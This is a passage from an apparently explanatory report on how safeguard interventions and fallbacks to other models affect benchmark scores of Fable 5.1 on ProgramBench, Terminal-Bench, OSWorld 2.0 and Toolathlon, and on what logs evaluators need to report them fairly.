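- The fallback log, which shows which model produced each part of the answer, and the rule for scoring it.
- For a follow-up, the item's chance of selection, the route, the exact prompt and the result, including any second refusal.

Whether R is recorded per run or per turn matters most in long tasks. Anthropic compared single agents with teams of agents on ProgramBench, where a system has to rebuild a program from its compiled version. A fallback produced at least one turn in 72% of runs but under 1% of all turns. An evaluator who records R per run would have to treat that 72% of runs as missing. Recording it per turn makes the gap look trivial, although a single turn can sometimes decide the outcome. Anthropic advises readers to use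 these scores only to compare the team arrangements with each other. Even that comparison could be misleading if some arrangements trigger more fallbacks than others.

Readers need the date of the safeguards because a score may still be cited after the system that produced it has changed. The Terminal-Bench footnote attributes the 5.1-point gap to "earlier" safeguards, so the gap may not apply to the version of Fable 5.1 that users got at launch.

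Scoring rules can also vary within one set of results. In Anthropic's tests on OSWorld 2.0, which involves operating a computer, Fable 5.1 scored zero on a task whenever a safeguard intervened. In the other tests, another model completed the blocked tasks in place of Fable 5.1: Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology. An average over these benchmarks would mix two definitions of S.

A missing fallback log can leave a ranking undecided. On Toolathlon, Fable 5.1 passed 77.8% of 324 trials with its safeguards on, while Opus 5 passed 80.6% with its safeguards off. A fallback completed all or part of 11 of Fable 5.1's trials, and classifiers ended another 4, which counted as failures. Fable 5.1's own pass rate could be anywhere from 74.4% to 82.4%, a range that includes Opus 5's score, depending on how many of the 11 trials passed because of the fallback and how Fable 5.1 would have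 done on all 15. A log of which of the 11 passed would narrow the range from 8 points to 4.6. Rerunning the 15 trials on Mythos 5.1 would remove the remaining uncertainty, apart from the usual variation between runs.
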